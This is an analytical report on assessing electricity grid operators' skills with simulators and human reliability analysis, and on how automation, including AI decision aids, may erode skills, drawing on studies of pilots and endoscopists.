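### Experts and novices in grid simulators

The three Australian operators had under one year, 15 years and nearly 30 years of experience, but they didn't work under comparable conditions. The newest operator worked beside the second in training and beside the third on live shifts, and the two veterans never did the same task. Afzal and colleagues say they can't compare the operators' performance or expertise.

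The only grid simulator study designed to compare expert and novice operators appears to be the one in Vermont, which had six operators and was inconclusive. So nobody has convincingly shown in a simulator that expert grid operators outperform novices. They probably do, at least on difficult faults, but companies have no published estimate of the difference.

A better study is feasible. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) describes a team at PNNL's research control room that combines human factors researchers with a professional trainer, and PNNL says researchers there can observe operators and replay scenarios. Above all, they would need many more than six operators.

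### Why scenario scores are hard to compare

The cost of realistic scenarios, the small number each operator sees and the variety of good solutions all affect what a score means.

The number of scenarios matters because an operator who does well on one fault may do badly on the next. Suppose the correlation between an operator's scores on any two scenarios is r = 0.3. The reliability of an average over n scenarios, on a scale from 0 to 1, is then

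reliability = nr / [1 + (n − 1)r]

If scores on any two scenarios correlate at r = 0.30, the reliability of an operator's average score is 0.30 with one scenario, 0.56 with three and 0.81 with ten. Testers commonly want at least 0.8 before making decisions about individuals. The value of r here is invented, since no published figure for grid operators seems to exist.

The Australian operators have one two-day training session a year, partly spent in classes. The three scenarios in the session studied took about five hours in total, so ten would take almost 17 hours per operator. Stopping each scenario after the diagnosis and first switching decision would leave time for many more, but it would miss how operators cope as an event continues.

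These sessions also involve two or three operators in each of two control rooms, so it would be unfair to credit or blame one person for how much load the team loses. To score individuals, a company can have trainers play the other roles from a script.

To allow for different solutions, a panel of operators should agree before the test on which plans are acceptable. One operator might supply the far half of Feeder 1 from Feeder 2 at once, while another moves half the customers now and the rest after the evening peak. If both plans keep the equipment within its limits, both should pass. Two assessors who don't know the operators' grades can then score the recordings independently. If they often disagree, the scoring rules need revising before anyone draws conclusions about the operators.

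### Estimating error with human reliability analysis

Even ten scenarios won't show how often an operator makes an error that happens once in a thousand jobs. Human reliability analysis tries to estimate such rates. Analysts first break a task into steps and work out how each could go wrong. They then take a nominal error probability, which applies under ordinary conditions, and multiply it by a factor for each condition that makes an error more or less likely:

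P = N × F₁ × F₂ × … × F₈

SPAR-H, a method developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), uses a nominal error probability, N, of 0.01 for a diagnosis and 0.001 for an action. The analyst adjusts N for eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the design of the controls and displays, fitness for duty, and work processes. In an NRC guide, the analyst also adjusts for dependence, where one error makes the next more likely, and then applies a minimum value so that several favourable factors can't produce an unrealistically small probability.

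Adams and Murchison proposed in 2019 to bring this kind of analysis to distribution control rooms. They argue that planned and unplanned switching fail in different ways:

| Phase | Planned switching | Unplanned switching |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | None listed | Operator diagnoses the cause incorrectly |
| Planning | Operator selects the wrong path | Operator chooses an unsuitable strategy |
| Execution | Operator fails to carry out the steps correctly | Operator fails to carry out the steps correctly, or responds incorrectly |

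Leaving the cell empty is a mistake, or at least too optimistic. Before a planned job, the operator has to judge whether the network can do without the equipment, and can get this wrong, for example by overlooking that another line is already out of service.

The Sandia proposal favours IDHEAS, which maps a task as a decision tree. At each branching point, the analyst considers which conditions could lead the operator down the wrong branch. This suits unplanned switching, where the next step depends on what the crew finds, and the method can also handle a fixed procedure. But IDHEAS is also a nuclear method, described in a 2017 report by Xing, Parry and colleagues, and Stacey Hendrickson is an author of both that report and the Sandia proposal. An analyst would still need a probability for each branch, and nobody has measured those for grid operators. How conditions should change the probabilities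 is unsettled even in nuclear power, where the regulator paid PNNL to evaluate the technical basis for the approach in a later version of IDHEAS.

The Sandia paper proposes an analysis but does not carry it out. Its listed next steps are to re-establish contact with electricity companies, choose a method and do the analysis. Sandia later joined Idaho National Laboratory on a project that Medema, Mohon and colleagues (2023) describe in *Human Reliability Analysis Regarding Electric Power Grid Reliability and Resiliency*. They interviewed operators from various utilities to understand their work and find likely causes of error, but the paper's abstract reports no error probabilities.

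### One diagnosis error, worked through

Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the probability that an operator places the fault on the wrong half of Feeder 1. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) lists the values below, which come from the 2005 SPAR-H manual that Blackman co-wrote. Every condition except experience is normal, so the other seven factors equal 1.

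| Experience and training | Multiplier | Probability of a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.5 | 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 1 in 200 |
| Nominal | 1 | 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, or 1 in 100 |
| Low | 10 | 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, or 1 in 10 |

(The 2007 paper prints 0.05 for high experience, which must be a misprint, because it gives the multiplier as 0.5.)

On these figures, an operator with little experience is 20 times as likely to misdiagnose the fault as one with a lot. That factor is the ratio of two multipliers, 10 and 0.5, neither of which is based on observations of grid operators. The nominal rate of 0.01 comes from THERP, a 1983 handbook for nuclear plants, which gives it for diagnosing an abnormal event in a control room within 30 minutes.

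Much of the 20-fold gap lacks support even from nuclear plants. Under heavy stress, THERP multiplies a skilled worker's error rate by 5 and a novice's by 10, a twofold difference. The 1995 version of SPAR-H took its multiplier of 10 for inexperience from that novice figure, so part of the multiplier reflected stress, which the current version also counts separately. Boring and Blackman list a THERP value of 2 beside SPAR-H's current multiplier of 10 for inexperience in diagnosis. THERP therefore supports a factor of about 2 in the gap. The remaining factor of 10 is based on expert judgement, and no part of the gap is based on grid data.

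The categories are also too broad to help with most decisions about grid operators. The SPAR-H manual describes low experience as less than six months of experience or training. Nearly all the operators in the studies so far would be rated nominal or high, so differences in experience could change their estimated error probabilities by a factor of two at most.

Multiplying the factors causes another problem. If an operator has little experience, extreme stress (a factor of 5) and barely enough time (10), the product is 0.01 × 10 × 5 × 10 = 5, which can't be a probability. For three or more adverse factors, the manual uses a corrected formula in which F is the product of all the factors:

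P = NF / [N(F − 1) + 1] = 5 / 5.99 ≈ 0.83

A highly experienced operator under the same pressure has only two adverse factors, so the ordinary formula applies and gives 0.01 × 0.5 × 5 × 10 = 0.25. The gap between the two operators shrinks from 20-fold to about threefold because of the arithmetic, and it may or may not shrink this way for real operators. Boring and Blackman accept that the factors may not multiply in practice and may overlap.

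Nuclear researchers can test such predictions. Forester, Liao and colleagues report a large study that compared analysts' predictions with how crews from a US nuclear plant performed in a simulator, but there is nothing comparable for the grid.

### Grid studies with borrowed numbers

Several researchers had applied human reliability analysis to the grid before Adams and Murchison, who believed they were the first. However, none of the studies below measured operators' error rates.

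Bao, Guo and colleagues (2016), in *Impact analysis of human factors on power system operation reliability*, analysed a ten-step switching job that brings a transformer at a Chinese substation from standby into service. They took generic error rates from CREAM, another established method, such as 0.003 for missing an action and 0.0005 for acting on the wrong object. If a step can go wrong in several ways with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance that at least one of them happens is

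1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

The estimated probability of error was 0.011 for one step, in which the operator checks a breaker and a voltage and closes two disconnectors, and 0.0753 for the whole job, before any adjustment for working conditions. A company that did ten such jobs a week would therefore expect about three errors a month, including those caught in time. It could check this estimate against its switching records and near-miss reports.

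Bao and colleagues didn't make that check. They adjusted the result for three invented sets of working conditions and found that each answer fell within the range CREAM gives for such conditions. They took this as proof that their method was valid, but it shows only that their version of CREAM is consistent with the original.

Other researchers have put borrowed error rates into models of cascading failures, in which one line's failure overloads others. Wang, Rahnamay-Naeini and colleagues, in *Impacts of Operators' Behavior on Reliability of Power Grids during Cascading Failures*, based their model on past blackouts and interviews with operators, but took the error multipliers from SPAR-H, which was developed for nuclear plants. They varied only the multipliers for time and stress. Once more than ten lines have failed, they assume operators have the minimum time they need and are under extreme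 stress, so the error probability for a diagnosis is 0.01 × 10 × 5 = 0.5. They multiply this by 1.5, their chosen weight for how much errors matter at that stage, and subtract the result from 1. That leaves 0.25, so these two multipliers and the assumed weight make the cascade only a quarter as likely to stop at each step as it would be with perfect operators.

*Correlating Grid-operators' Performance with Cascading Failures in Smart-Grids* (2019) extends this line of work by making operator error depend on training and experience as well as the state of the grid. Models like these can show which assumptions about operators most affect the size of a blackout, but not whether those assumptions are right.

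### What operators report

For now, operators' own reports are a better guide to what to study. In *An Analysis of Grid Operator Survey Responses*, Fallon, Jefferson and Andersen (2022) asked 20 control room operators about weaknesses in the operators, the technology and how the two interact. The most common weaknesses during a shift were inexperience, high mental workload and fatigue.

Twenty people are too few to represent the industry, and they reported their experiences and opinions, so the survey gives no error rates. A common problem may also do less damage than a rare one. Still, the results suggest what to vary in a simulator. Fatigue seems especially worth testing because the survey results conflict with the models' estimates. Bao and colleagues' model, which uses weights that experts chose, puts the chance of an error during the first ten hours of continuous work below 0.0007, even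 in the worst of three situations. If that were right, fatigue would hardly matter on a normal shift. A company could test this cheaply by giving operators matched short scenarios at the start and end of a night shift.

### Which measure to use

| Purpose | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an operator may work alone | Correct diagnosis and safe switching over about ten short scenarios | Takes many hours of simulator time |
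| Choose what an operator should practise | Separate scores for detection, diagnosis, switching and communication | One bad scenario may be chance |
| Find out whether an operator understood an event | Questions during a freeze or while the scenario runs | Freezes test memory, and live questions can give hints |
| Find out which tasks or displays overload operators | NASA-TLX or Workload Profile for each phase, with eye tracking if practical | Low workload may mean that the operator missed the problem |
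| Compare groups of operators, or work with and without a decision aid | Diagnosis, safety and avoidable load lost on the same scenarios | Needs far more than six operators |
| List the errors that training and design should prevent | The task breakdown from human reliability analysis, without the probabilities | Depends on the analysts thinking of every error |
| Estimate how often errors happen | Switching records and near-miss reports | Staff may not report errors that they caught in time |
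| Decide which conditions to study first | A survey of operators | Shows what operators notice, which may not be what causes most errors |

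## Identifying the skills that automation may erode

A company that scores its operators can also check whether their scores fall after software takes over part of the work. If they do, the company needs to know what kind of loss has occurred. Suppose an aid that suggests fault locations gives the wrong one.

- **A skill that fades.** An operator used to check the recloser's history before sending a crew. After three years with the aid, the operator no longer remembers what the history would reveal. This is skill decay.
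- **A skill never gained.** An apprentice has always had the aid and never learned to connect repeated recloser operations with a branch touching the line.
- **A skill held but not used.** An operator could see that the suggestion conflicts with the recloser's history, but doesn't look. This is overreliance.

Three operators who use an aid to locate faults may all send a crew to the wrong road for different reasons: one has the skill to locate the fault but relied on the aid, one has lost the skill, and one never had it. To tell them apart, a trainer can switch the aid off and give them similar faults. The first operator should do well, while the other two will struggle. Only an earlier test score can show whether a struggling operator once had the skill, so a company that installs the aid before testing its operators may never find out.

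### Bainbridge's argument

The classic argument that automation creates these problems comes from Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*. She wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Her reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator is left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks", chiefly monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.
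2. Skills need use. Manual control loses its fine timing, and people find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom need. They also acquire that knowledge by using it and seeing the results, so classroom teaching alone is a poor substitute.
3. An operator who is running a process knows what it is doing now and has already worked out what to do next. This takes time to build up. Some operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has only been monitoring may have to take over without any of this.
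4. Monitoring is also hard. People can't watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour, so an alarm system has to do it, and then someone has to notice when the alarm system fails. Nor can an operator check every decision of a computer that works faster and with more information. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.
5. Automation tends to hand over control when something has gone wrong. The operator then needs more skill than usual, and has less.
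6. The most reliable automation may therefore need the most spending on training, because its operators so rarely get to intervene.

Bainbridge also explains why the damage may appear late. The people who monitored the automated plants of her day had once run them by hand, and the new systems were "riding on their skills". A grid company could likewise automate fault location, see no decline for ten years, and discover the problem when its experienced operators retire.

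Automation can also hide a developing fault that the operator is supposed to catch, because an automatic controller may compensate for it. On a grid, voltage-control equipment could do this until it reached the end of its range, leaving the operator with a problem that had been growing for an hour.

The argument is persuasive, but it rests mostly on reasoning, with support from a few studies of process operators and of vigilance. Bainbridge also makes an important exception for operators who deal with frequent alarms, because they get plenty of practice in their normal work. The 14 operators at Green Mountain Power handled about a thousand outages a month between them, so they are unlikely to forget how to recognize one. The argument applies more strongly to a transmission operator whose network rarely fails, and to unusual faults in any control room.

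Training may not be a complete answer either. Bainbridge described how a solution can make the problem worse, and *The ironies of ‘human factors’* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends this idea to training, procedures and design. Bainbridge herself had noticed an example in training, where companies teach operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence in situations the instructions don't cover.

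### Transmission operators tested a year apart

The most direct evidence from grid operators is a study that Wiggins and colleagues published online in 2024 and in print in 2025. They recruited from three transmission companies in Australia and New Zealand, where there were about 80 experienced operators. The 21 participants were all men, aged 26 to 59, who had worked as operators for an average of 10.8 years.

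The participants took EXPERTise, the test of cue utilisation, twice, a year apart. On the second occasion they also rated their job from 1 (boring) to 6 (exciting), and said whether their last formal training was within the past month, two months, three months or longer ago. The researchers then used regression to see how far four factors could account for the differences between operators' Year 2 scores. They added the factors one at a time:

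| Factor, in order of entry | Additional variance explained | p |
|---|---|---|
| Years of experience as an operator | 2% | 0.521 |
| Year 1 score | 20.9% | 0.04 |
| Recency of formal training | 4% | 0.34 |
| Job excitement | 28.3% | 0.005 |

Together the four factors explain about 55% of the variance, or 45% after adjusting for the number of predictors and the small sample. Wiggins and colleagues conclude that recent training and an exciting job may help operators keep their capacity for situational assessment.

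The result for training is weak. Adding training to the model explained only 4% more of the variance, which was not significant. Training became significant once job excitement was also in the model, but the researchers suspect that this reflects a link between training and job excitement. The question about training was also crude, because an operator who trained four months ago gave the same answer as one who trained four years ago.

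Excitement has the largest figure in the table, but the researchers asked about it only in Year 2, around the time of the second test. Exciting work may help operators maintain their skills, but it is just as possible that skilled operators enjoy the job more or that their managers give them more interesting work. A Year 1 rating would have helped to separate these explanations by showing whether bored operators' skills later declined.

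The study also can't show whether operators got worse. Regression explains why some operators score higher than others, and a decline shared by everyone leaves those differences unchanged. The researchers also appear to have standardised the scores within each year, which would remove any shared decline because standardised scores only compare operators with each other. The paper lists the raw averages for each year but doesn't test whether they changed.

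The researchers also did not measure how much automation each operator worked with. They describe automation as a reason to worry about boredom and lost practice, but they had no comparison group with less automation and no record of whether anyone's job changed during the year.

The statistics also contain two slips. With four predictors, the reported 17 degrees of freedom imply 17 + 4 + 1 = 22 people, one more than the paper reports. The F value for the Year 1 score, 2.83, also doesn't fit its p-value of 0.04. It matches the F value for experience and the Year 1 score together, so someone probably copied the wrong number. The right value would be about 5.1, which fits the p-value. Neither slip changes the conclusions, but in a sample this small it matters who the extra person was.

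The paper gives too little attention to the Year 1 score's modest share of 20.9%. That share corresponds to a correlation of about 0.46, so the operators' ranking changed a good deal in a year. Some operators may have improved while others declined, or the test may be noisy. A company that tested its operators once a year could easily mistake such noise for skill decay.

The study gives companies a reason to ask operators whether their job bores them. It doesn't show whether automation erodes grid operators' skills.

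### Airline pilots

Airline pilots also spend much of their time supervising automation and have to take over when it fails. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator for about five hours each. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft.

The 16 pilots' manual skills had lasted well, although only two said they at least sometimes practised without the autopilot or the flight director, which shows the pilot what control movements to make. Most could still scan the instruments and hold a course, but they had more trouble controlling speed when they had to abandon a landing.

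The pilots did worse at keeping track of the flight. The researchers had them navigate by radio beacons, without the flight computer and its map. Nearly all the pilots remembered how to tune the equipment, but seven of 16 misjudged the point at which they should abandon the landing, and six then failed to fly the published heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. Most of the serious mistakes came from failing to check the chart, work out where the aircraft was and decide what came next.

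The researchers also made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the system that normally warns of failures.

| Faulty instrument | Said something was wrong | Cross-checked other instruments | Diagnosed the problem | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| One heading indicator | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
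| All airspeed readings | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 came close to a stall |

Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong. For the altimeter and the heading indicator, pilots could find a correct reading elsewhere in the cockpit, but about a third didn't visibly look for one. A grid operator could make the same mistake by remarking that a voltage looks odd and then carrying on with the switching.

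These results fit Bainbridge's argument, but they don't prove that automation caused the errors. Nobody had tested the same pilots years earlier or compared them with pilots who had flown without automation. Navigating by beacons may also be harder than holding a course. An older experiment that Casner and colleagues cite makes decay more plausible. In 1971, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots, stopped them flying for four months and found a similar pattern: their hand-eye skills were largely intact, but their cognitive skills were much worse.

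Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots at intervals what they were thinking about. The more often pilots' thoughts wandered from the flight, the more navigation errors they made (a correlation of 0.56) and the more trouble they had with the airspeed failure (0.76). This resembles the result for job excitement in grid operators and has the same weakness. Attention may preserve skill, or the attentive pilots may have been better to begin with.

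Other studies are less reassuring about manual skill. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation, and they performed below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hörmann had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand and found that recent practice predicted fine control better than total flying experience did. The findings may differ because Casner and colleagues counted only large deviations, such as more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude, and a pilot can lose some precision without straying that far.

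*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, looked more closely at which cognitive skills fade. It compared eight pilots who were flying regularly with eight who had been away for 6 to 12 months and eight who had been away for 12 to 24 months. The skills of collecting information, combining it and estimating seemed to fade more than those of predicting, planning and communicating. Knowledge of how the aircraft's automation works was also vulnerable. The groups were small, and the study was about time away from flying, whereas an operator with a decision aid still works every day. But an operator needs the skills that seemed to fade most during the first few minutes of an unexplained outage.

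### Endoscopists

Colonoscopy is useful for comparison because doctors use an AI aid with some patients but not others. They use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and the aid marks suspicious areas on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced an AI aid in late 2021. After that, the aid was on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the aid in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which the endoscopist found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) that remained significant after adjustment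 for patients' age and sex.

If the aid caused this, it did so very quickly, in people who had been doctors for an average of nearly 28 years. But several other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first. An outside expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) suggested that the increased workload might explain the result.

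The examinations with the aid on give another reason for doubt. In an earlier trial, the same device had raised detection by about a fifth, which would take the original 28.4% to about 34%, but the endoscopists found adenomas in only 25.3% of these examinations. Either they had become worse at finding adenomas even with the aid, or the patients in the second period had fewer to find. The reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients, so it's hard to rule out a change in the mix of patients.

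A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after use of an aid. They counted the examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

| Endoscopists | Before the aid | With the aid | After its removal |
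|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last phases. This result is better evidence than the Polish study on whether a loss of skill persists, but it doesn't rule out a loss. The less experienced endoscopists had well over a year between those phases, and ordinary learning in that time could have hidden a loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations after the aid was removed. The experienced group didn't benefit from the aid, so they may never have relied on it much.

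The two studies could both be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using the aid on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the aid is gone. If so, the Polish endoscopists still had the skill but were in the habit of waiting for the screen to mark things. The most dangerous time in a control room would then be the first hour after an aid goes down, before operators resume searching for themselves.

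In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats the Polish result as a signal that needs testing. This seems right, and Budzyń and colleagues say much the same in their reply to letters about the study.

There is less evidence on whether automation keeps newcomers from gaining skills, and some of it suggests that automation helps them learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that endoscopists who trained with an aid did better in their later independent work than those who trained conventionally, though the study had only six endoscopists. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a review of five randomised trials, found that aids help trainees while the aids are on, but calls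 their effect on later unaided performance the priority question for research. An aid may teach learners by pointing out things they would have missed, or it may remove their need to look. Which happens may depend on whether the learner makes a judgement before seeing the answer.

### The case for letting some skills go

A fall in unaided performance isn't always a reason to worry. In one of the letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that the Polish endoscopists may have shifted their effort to other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. They call this "skill reallocation" and say it becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the automation is absent or wrong. By analogy, an operator who no longer sorts two hundred alarms could spend the time questioning the crew more carefully.

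This is plausible, but nobody has shown that it happened in Poland, and people don't always use spare attention well. In the study by Casner and colleagues, pilots' thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, and about 7% of the time with neither autopilot nor flight director.

Some skills become obsolete. Svensson's thesis describes a new method in the Nordic countries that calculates how much power the lines can carry, replacing rules of thumb. If the calculation is better, few people will miss the rules. The thesis also mentions new skills operators will need, such as understanding algorithms and fixing bugs. A company can let an old skill go if operators would never need it when the new tool fails. Losing the ability to draw a neat diagram by hand matters little, for example, but operators still need to know which feeders can supply the hospital.

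Even when a skill is worth having, the aid may be worth more. Suppose operators diagnose 80% of faults correctly without an aid and 90% with one, but their unaided accuracy drops to 60% once they depend on it. The aid is unavailable for one fault in a hundred. Over 100 faults:

Errors avoided while the aid works: 99 × (0.90 − 0.80) = 9.9

Errors added while it doesn't: 1 × (0.80 − 0.60) = 0.2

Whether the aid does more good than harm depends on how harmful errors are when it fails. With these invented numbers, it does more good unless an error during its failure is about 50 times as harmful as an ordinary one (9.9/0.2). That's unlikely for a distribution company whose aid fails at random. But a transmission company's aid may fail *because* the network is in an unusual state, when one wrong diagnosis could help to black out a region. Such an error could easily be more than 50 times as harmful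 as an ordinary one.

### Six skills at risk in the control room

The one-year retest gives a single score for cue utilisation, so it can't show which of an operator's skills are most at risk. The ratings in the last column below come mainly from pilots and endoscopists, and the practice column is estimated from descriptions of operators' work.

| Skill | Practice now | Likely replacement | Evidence of erosion |
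|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing faults from alarms | Often for routine faults, rarely for difficult ones | Software that groups alarms and suggests a cause | Moderate for pilots, conflicting for endoscopists |
| Keeping a mental map of the network | Most shifts | Live diagrams and automatic fault location | Moderate, from pilots who navigated without a map |
| Writing switching orders under pressure | Rarely, though planned orders are common | Software that proposes a plan | Weak |
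| Balancing and controlling voltage manually | Often, until automation takes over | Automatic activation of reserves and voltage control | Weak |
| Restoring the network after a blackout | Almost only in training | Software that proposes a restoration sequence | Weak |
| Judging whether data are wrong | Whenever a reading looks odd | Automatic filtering and correction of readings | Moderate, from pilots with faulty instruments |

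**Diagnosis** is an early target for AI. *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, by a working group of CIGRE, an international association for power engineers, includes alarm management among five uses chosen for their maturity and the industry's interest in them. An aid could take away practice in discussing a diagnosis as well as in making one. In Svensson, Osvalder and Borell (2024), *Navigating the Future Control Room*, transmission staff describe operators who analyse incoming data separately and hold a short meeting when they disagree. Interviewees hoped decision support would remove the risk of differing views. It might, but in those meetings operators have to defend a diagnosis and hear someone else's. If software removes the need for the meeting, a newcomer may never hear why a veteran would have read the same alarms differently.

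Operators use their **mental map** whenever they predict what a switch will do before checking the screen. A good live diagram reduces the need for this, much as the flight computer's map did for the pilots, who could still operate the older equipment but often lost track of where they were. An operator might similarly remember how to open every switch but not realise that one of them carries the only remaining supply to a town. The Vermont question about sketching the subtransmission network would be a simple test for this kind of loss.

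**Switching orders** can be planned or written in an emergency, and an average across both would be misleading. Operators may write planned orders every day, with time to check them and a colleague to ask. Writing one in an emergency is a different task, and software that proposes restoration plans would take away much of the practice. The simulator operator in Vermont who followed a plan for the wrong outage relied too much on such software, but that isn't evidence that the operator's skills had decayed.

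Operators may also avoid practising by hand for fear of looking bad. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), a trade report, says that pilots avoid manual flying because they don't want to trigger alerts in flight data monitoring systems. An operator whose company tracks restoration times has a similar reason to accept the software's plan.

**Manual balancing** could go from frequent to rare very quickly. Nordic operators have mainly activated one type of reserve by telephone, and Svensson describes a change that lets the system activate it automatically. The finding that pilots' manual skills held up is little reassurance here, because balancing by hand is "manual" only in the sense that a person decides how much reserve to call on, from whom and when. It is more like the navigation tasks that the pilots found difficult.

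**Voltage control** is already partly automatic, and how often operators do it themselves varies between networks. Operators can understand how a line affects voltage and still be slow to act on that knowledge, as Greitzer and Podmore's restoration scenario illustrates, though the scenario may have been scripted. If automation gave them less practice, they would probably become slower.

**Restoration after a blackout** is too rare for operators to practice day to day, so they maintain the skills it requires through ordinary work. To restore a network, they have to control voltage, write switching orders, keep track of what is connected and decide which readings to trust, all under pressure. If automation takes over the ordinary work, an annual restoration exercise has to maintain all of these skills, and a company that sees poor results may blame the exercise rather than the loss of daily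 practice.

**Judging whether data are wrong** should be the first skill a company tests, because operators need it to decide when to stop trusting the automation and it is easy to lose without noticing. State estimation already picks out suspect measurements, and better software will remove more of them before operators see them. The few that get through will be the ones the software couldn't recognise. The pilots' results suggest that a test should record whether an operator notices an odd reading, whether they look for a second source, and how they handle the switching in the meantime.

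## Choosing which decisions to automate

A company that wants its operators to keep a skill has to leave them some of the work that uses it. "Automating fault location" could mean putting the alarms on a map, naming the damaged section, proposing which switches to open, or opening them. Each leaves the operator different work, so the company has to choose which parts of a decision to automate, and how fully.

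### Four stages of a decision

In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed a scheme that describes this choice. Automation can take over work at four stages:

1. **Gathering information**, such as collecting measurements and filtering alarms.
2. **Analysing it**, such as working out what has failed.
3. **Choosing an action.**
4. **Carrying it out.**

Each stage has its own level of automation, from none to complete. Software could diagnose a fault by itself and leave the remedy to the operator, or it could respond automatically once the operator has diagnosed the fault.

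There are many possible levels for choosing an action. From least to most automated, the software might:

- list the possible actions
- recommend one
- carry out its recommendation if the operator approves
- carry it out unless the operator vetoes it within a set time
- act, then inform the operator
- act without informing anyone.

If the operator is busy on the phone to a crew and doesn't respond, software that needs approval does nothing, while software that allows a veto goes ahead, even though the two look similar on a screen.

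Consider again the two parallel lines, each rated for 100 megawatts (MW). One fails, and the other now carries 120.

| Stage | Little automation | Partial automation | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Operator looks up the flow on each nearby line | Software collects the readings and the operator picks out the relevant ones | Software shows only the readings that bear on the overload |
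| Analysing | Operator works out the cause and how long the line can bear the load | Software calculates the time left and the operator finds the cause | Software gives the cause, the time left and the next failure to worry about |
| Choosing | Operator thinks of a remedy | Software lists remedies and their effects | Software selects one |
| Carrying out | Operator phones the power plants | Operator sends all the instructions with one command | Software sends the instructions |

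Suppose the line can carry 120 MW for 15 minutes before it has to be relieved. The operator can relieve it by reducing output at a plant on one side and raising it at a plant on the other. If each megawatt moved this way takes 0.4 MW off the line, the operator has to move 20/0.4 = 50 MW to take 20 MW off the line. Plants that change output by 5 MW a minute need ten minutes to do that, which leaves the operator five minutes to notice the overload, understand it, choose a remedy and give the instructions.

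Software that did the gathering and analysis might save three of those five minutes and still leave the choice to the operator. If the line could bear the load for only ten minutes, there would be no time to think at all, and the company would need a faster remedy or an automatic one. (The figures are invented.)

### What happens as automation increases

The main evidence on how far to go is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues. They combined 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation, where a higher level or a later stage counted as more. Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each one and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings. Without ties, it is

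τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A τ of +1 means that every step up in automation came with a higher score, and −1 means that every step came with a lower one.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ | p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |
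| Workload that participants reported | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance but worse performance when people had to take over manually. The researchers call this the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall further. They found no level of automation low enough to avoid this decline.

The benefit to routine work is solid, but the harms are less certain than the paper suggests. Its tests are one-tailed, so they count only evidence in the direction the researchers expected. Two-tailed tests would double the p-values, to about 0.06 for performance after a breakdown and 0.10 for situation awareness, and neither would be significant. The p-value for workload also seems to be wrong, because the reported t value of −1.284 for 12 experiments gives a one-tailed p of about 0.11, twice the printed figure.

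The most influential finding is that the harm begins when automation goes beyond analysis and helps to choose the action. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues conclude that operators who may have to take over should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions. They reason that people understand a situation better when they have had to decide what to do about it.

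But the −0.90 appears to rest on two experiments, because only two of the six have a result for performance after a breakdown (−0.816 and −1). Two of the meta-analysis's authors worked on both. The boundary between analysis and action may well be real, but two experiments from one group aren't enough to establish it.

It is also uncertain how far any of this applies to a control room. All but four of the 18 experiments used students, and the three with experts involved pilots, air traffic control and unmanned aircraft. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that researchers can use such experiments to predict performance in complex work at all, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways nobody can deduce in advance. That seems too pessimistic as a general rule, since a grid company has to make some prediction about performance before it buys software, but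 their doubt is a good reason to test an aid with the company's own operators before trusting the averages.

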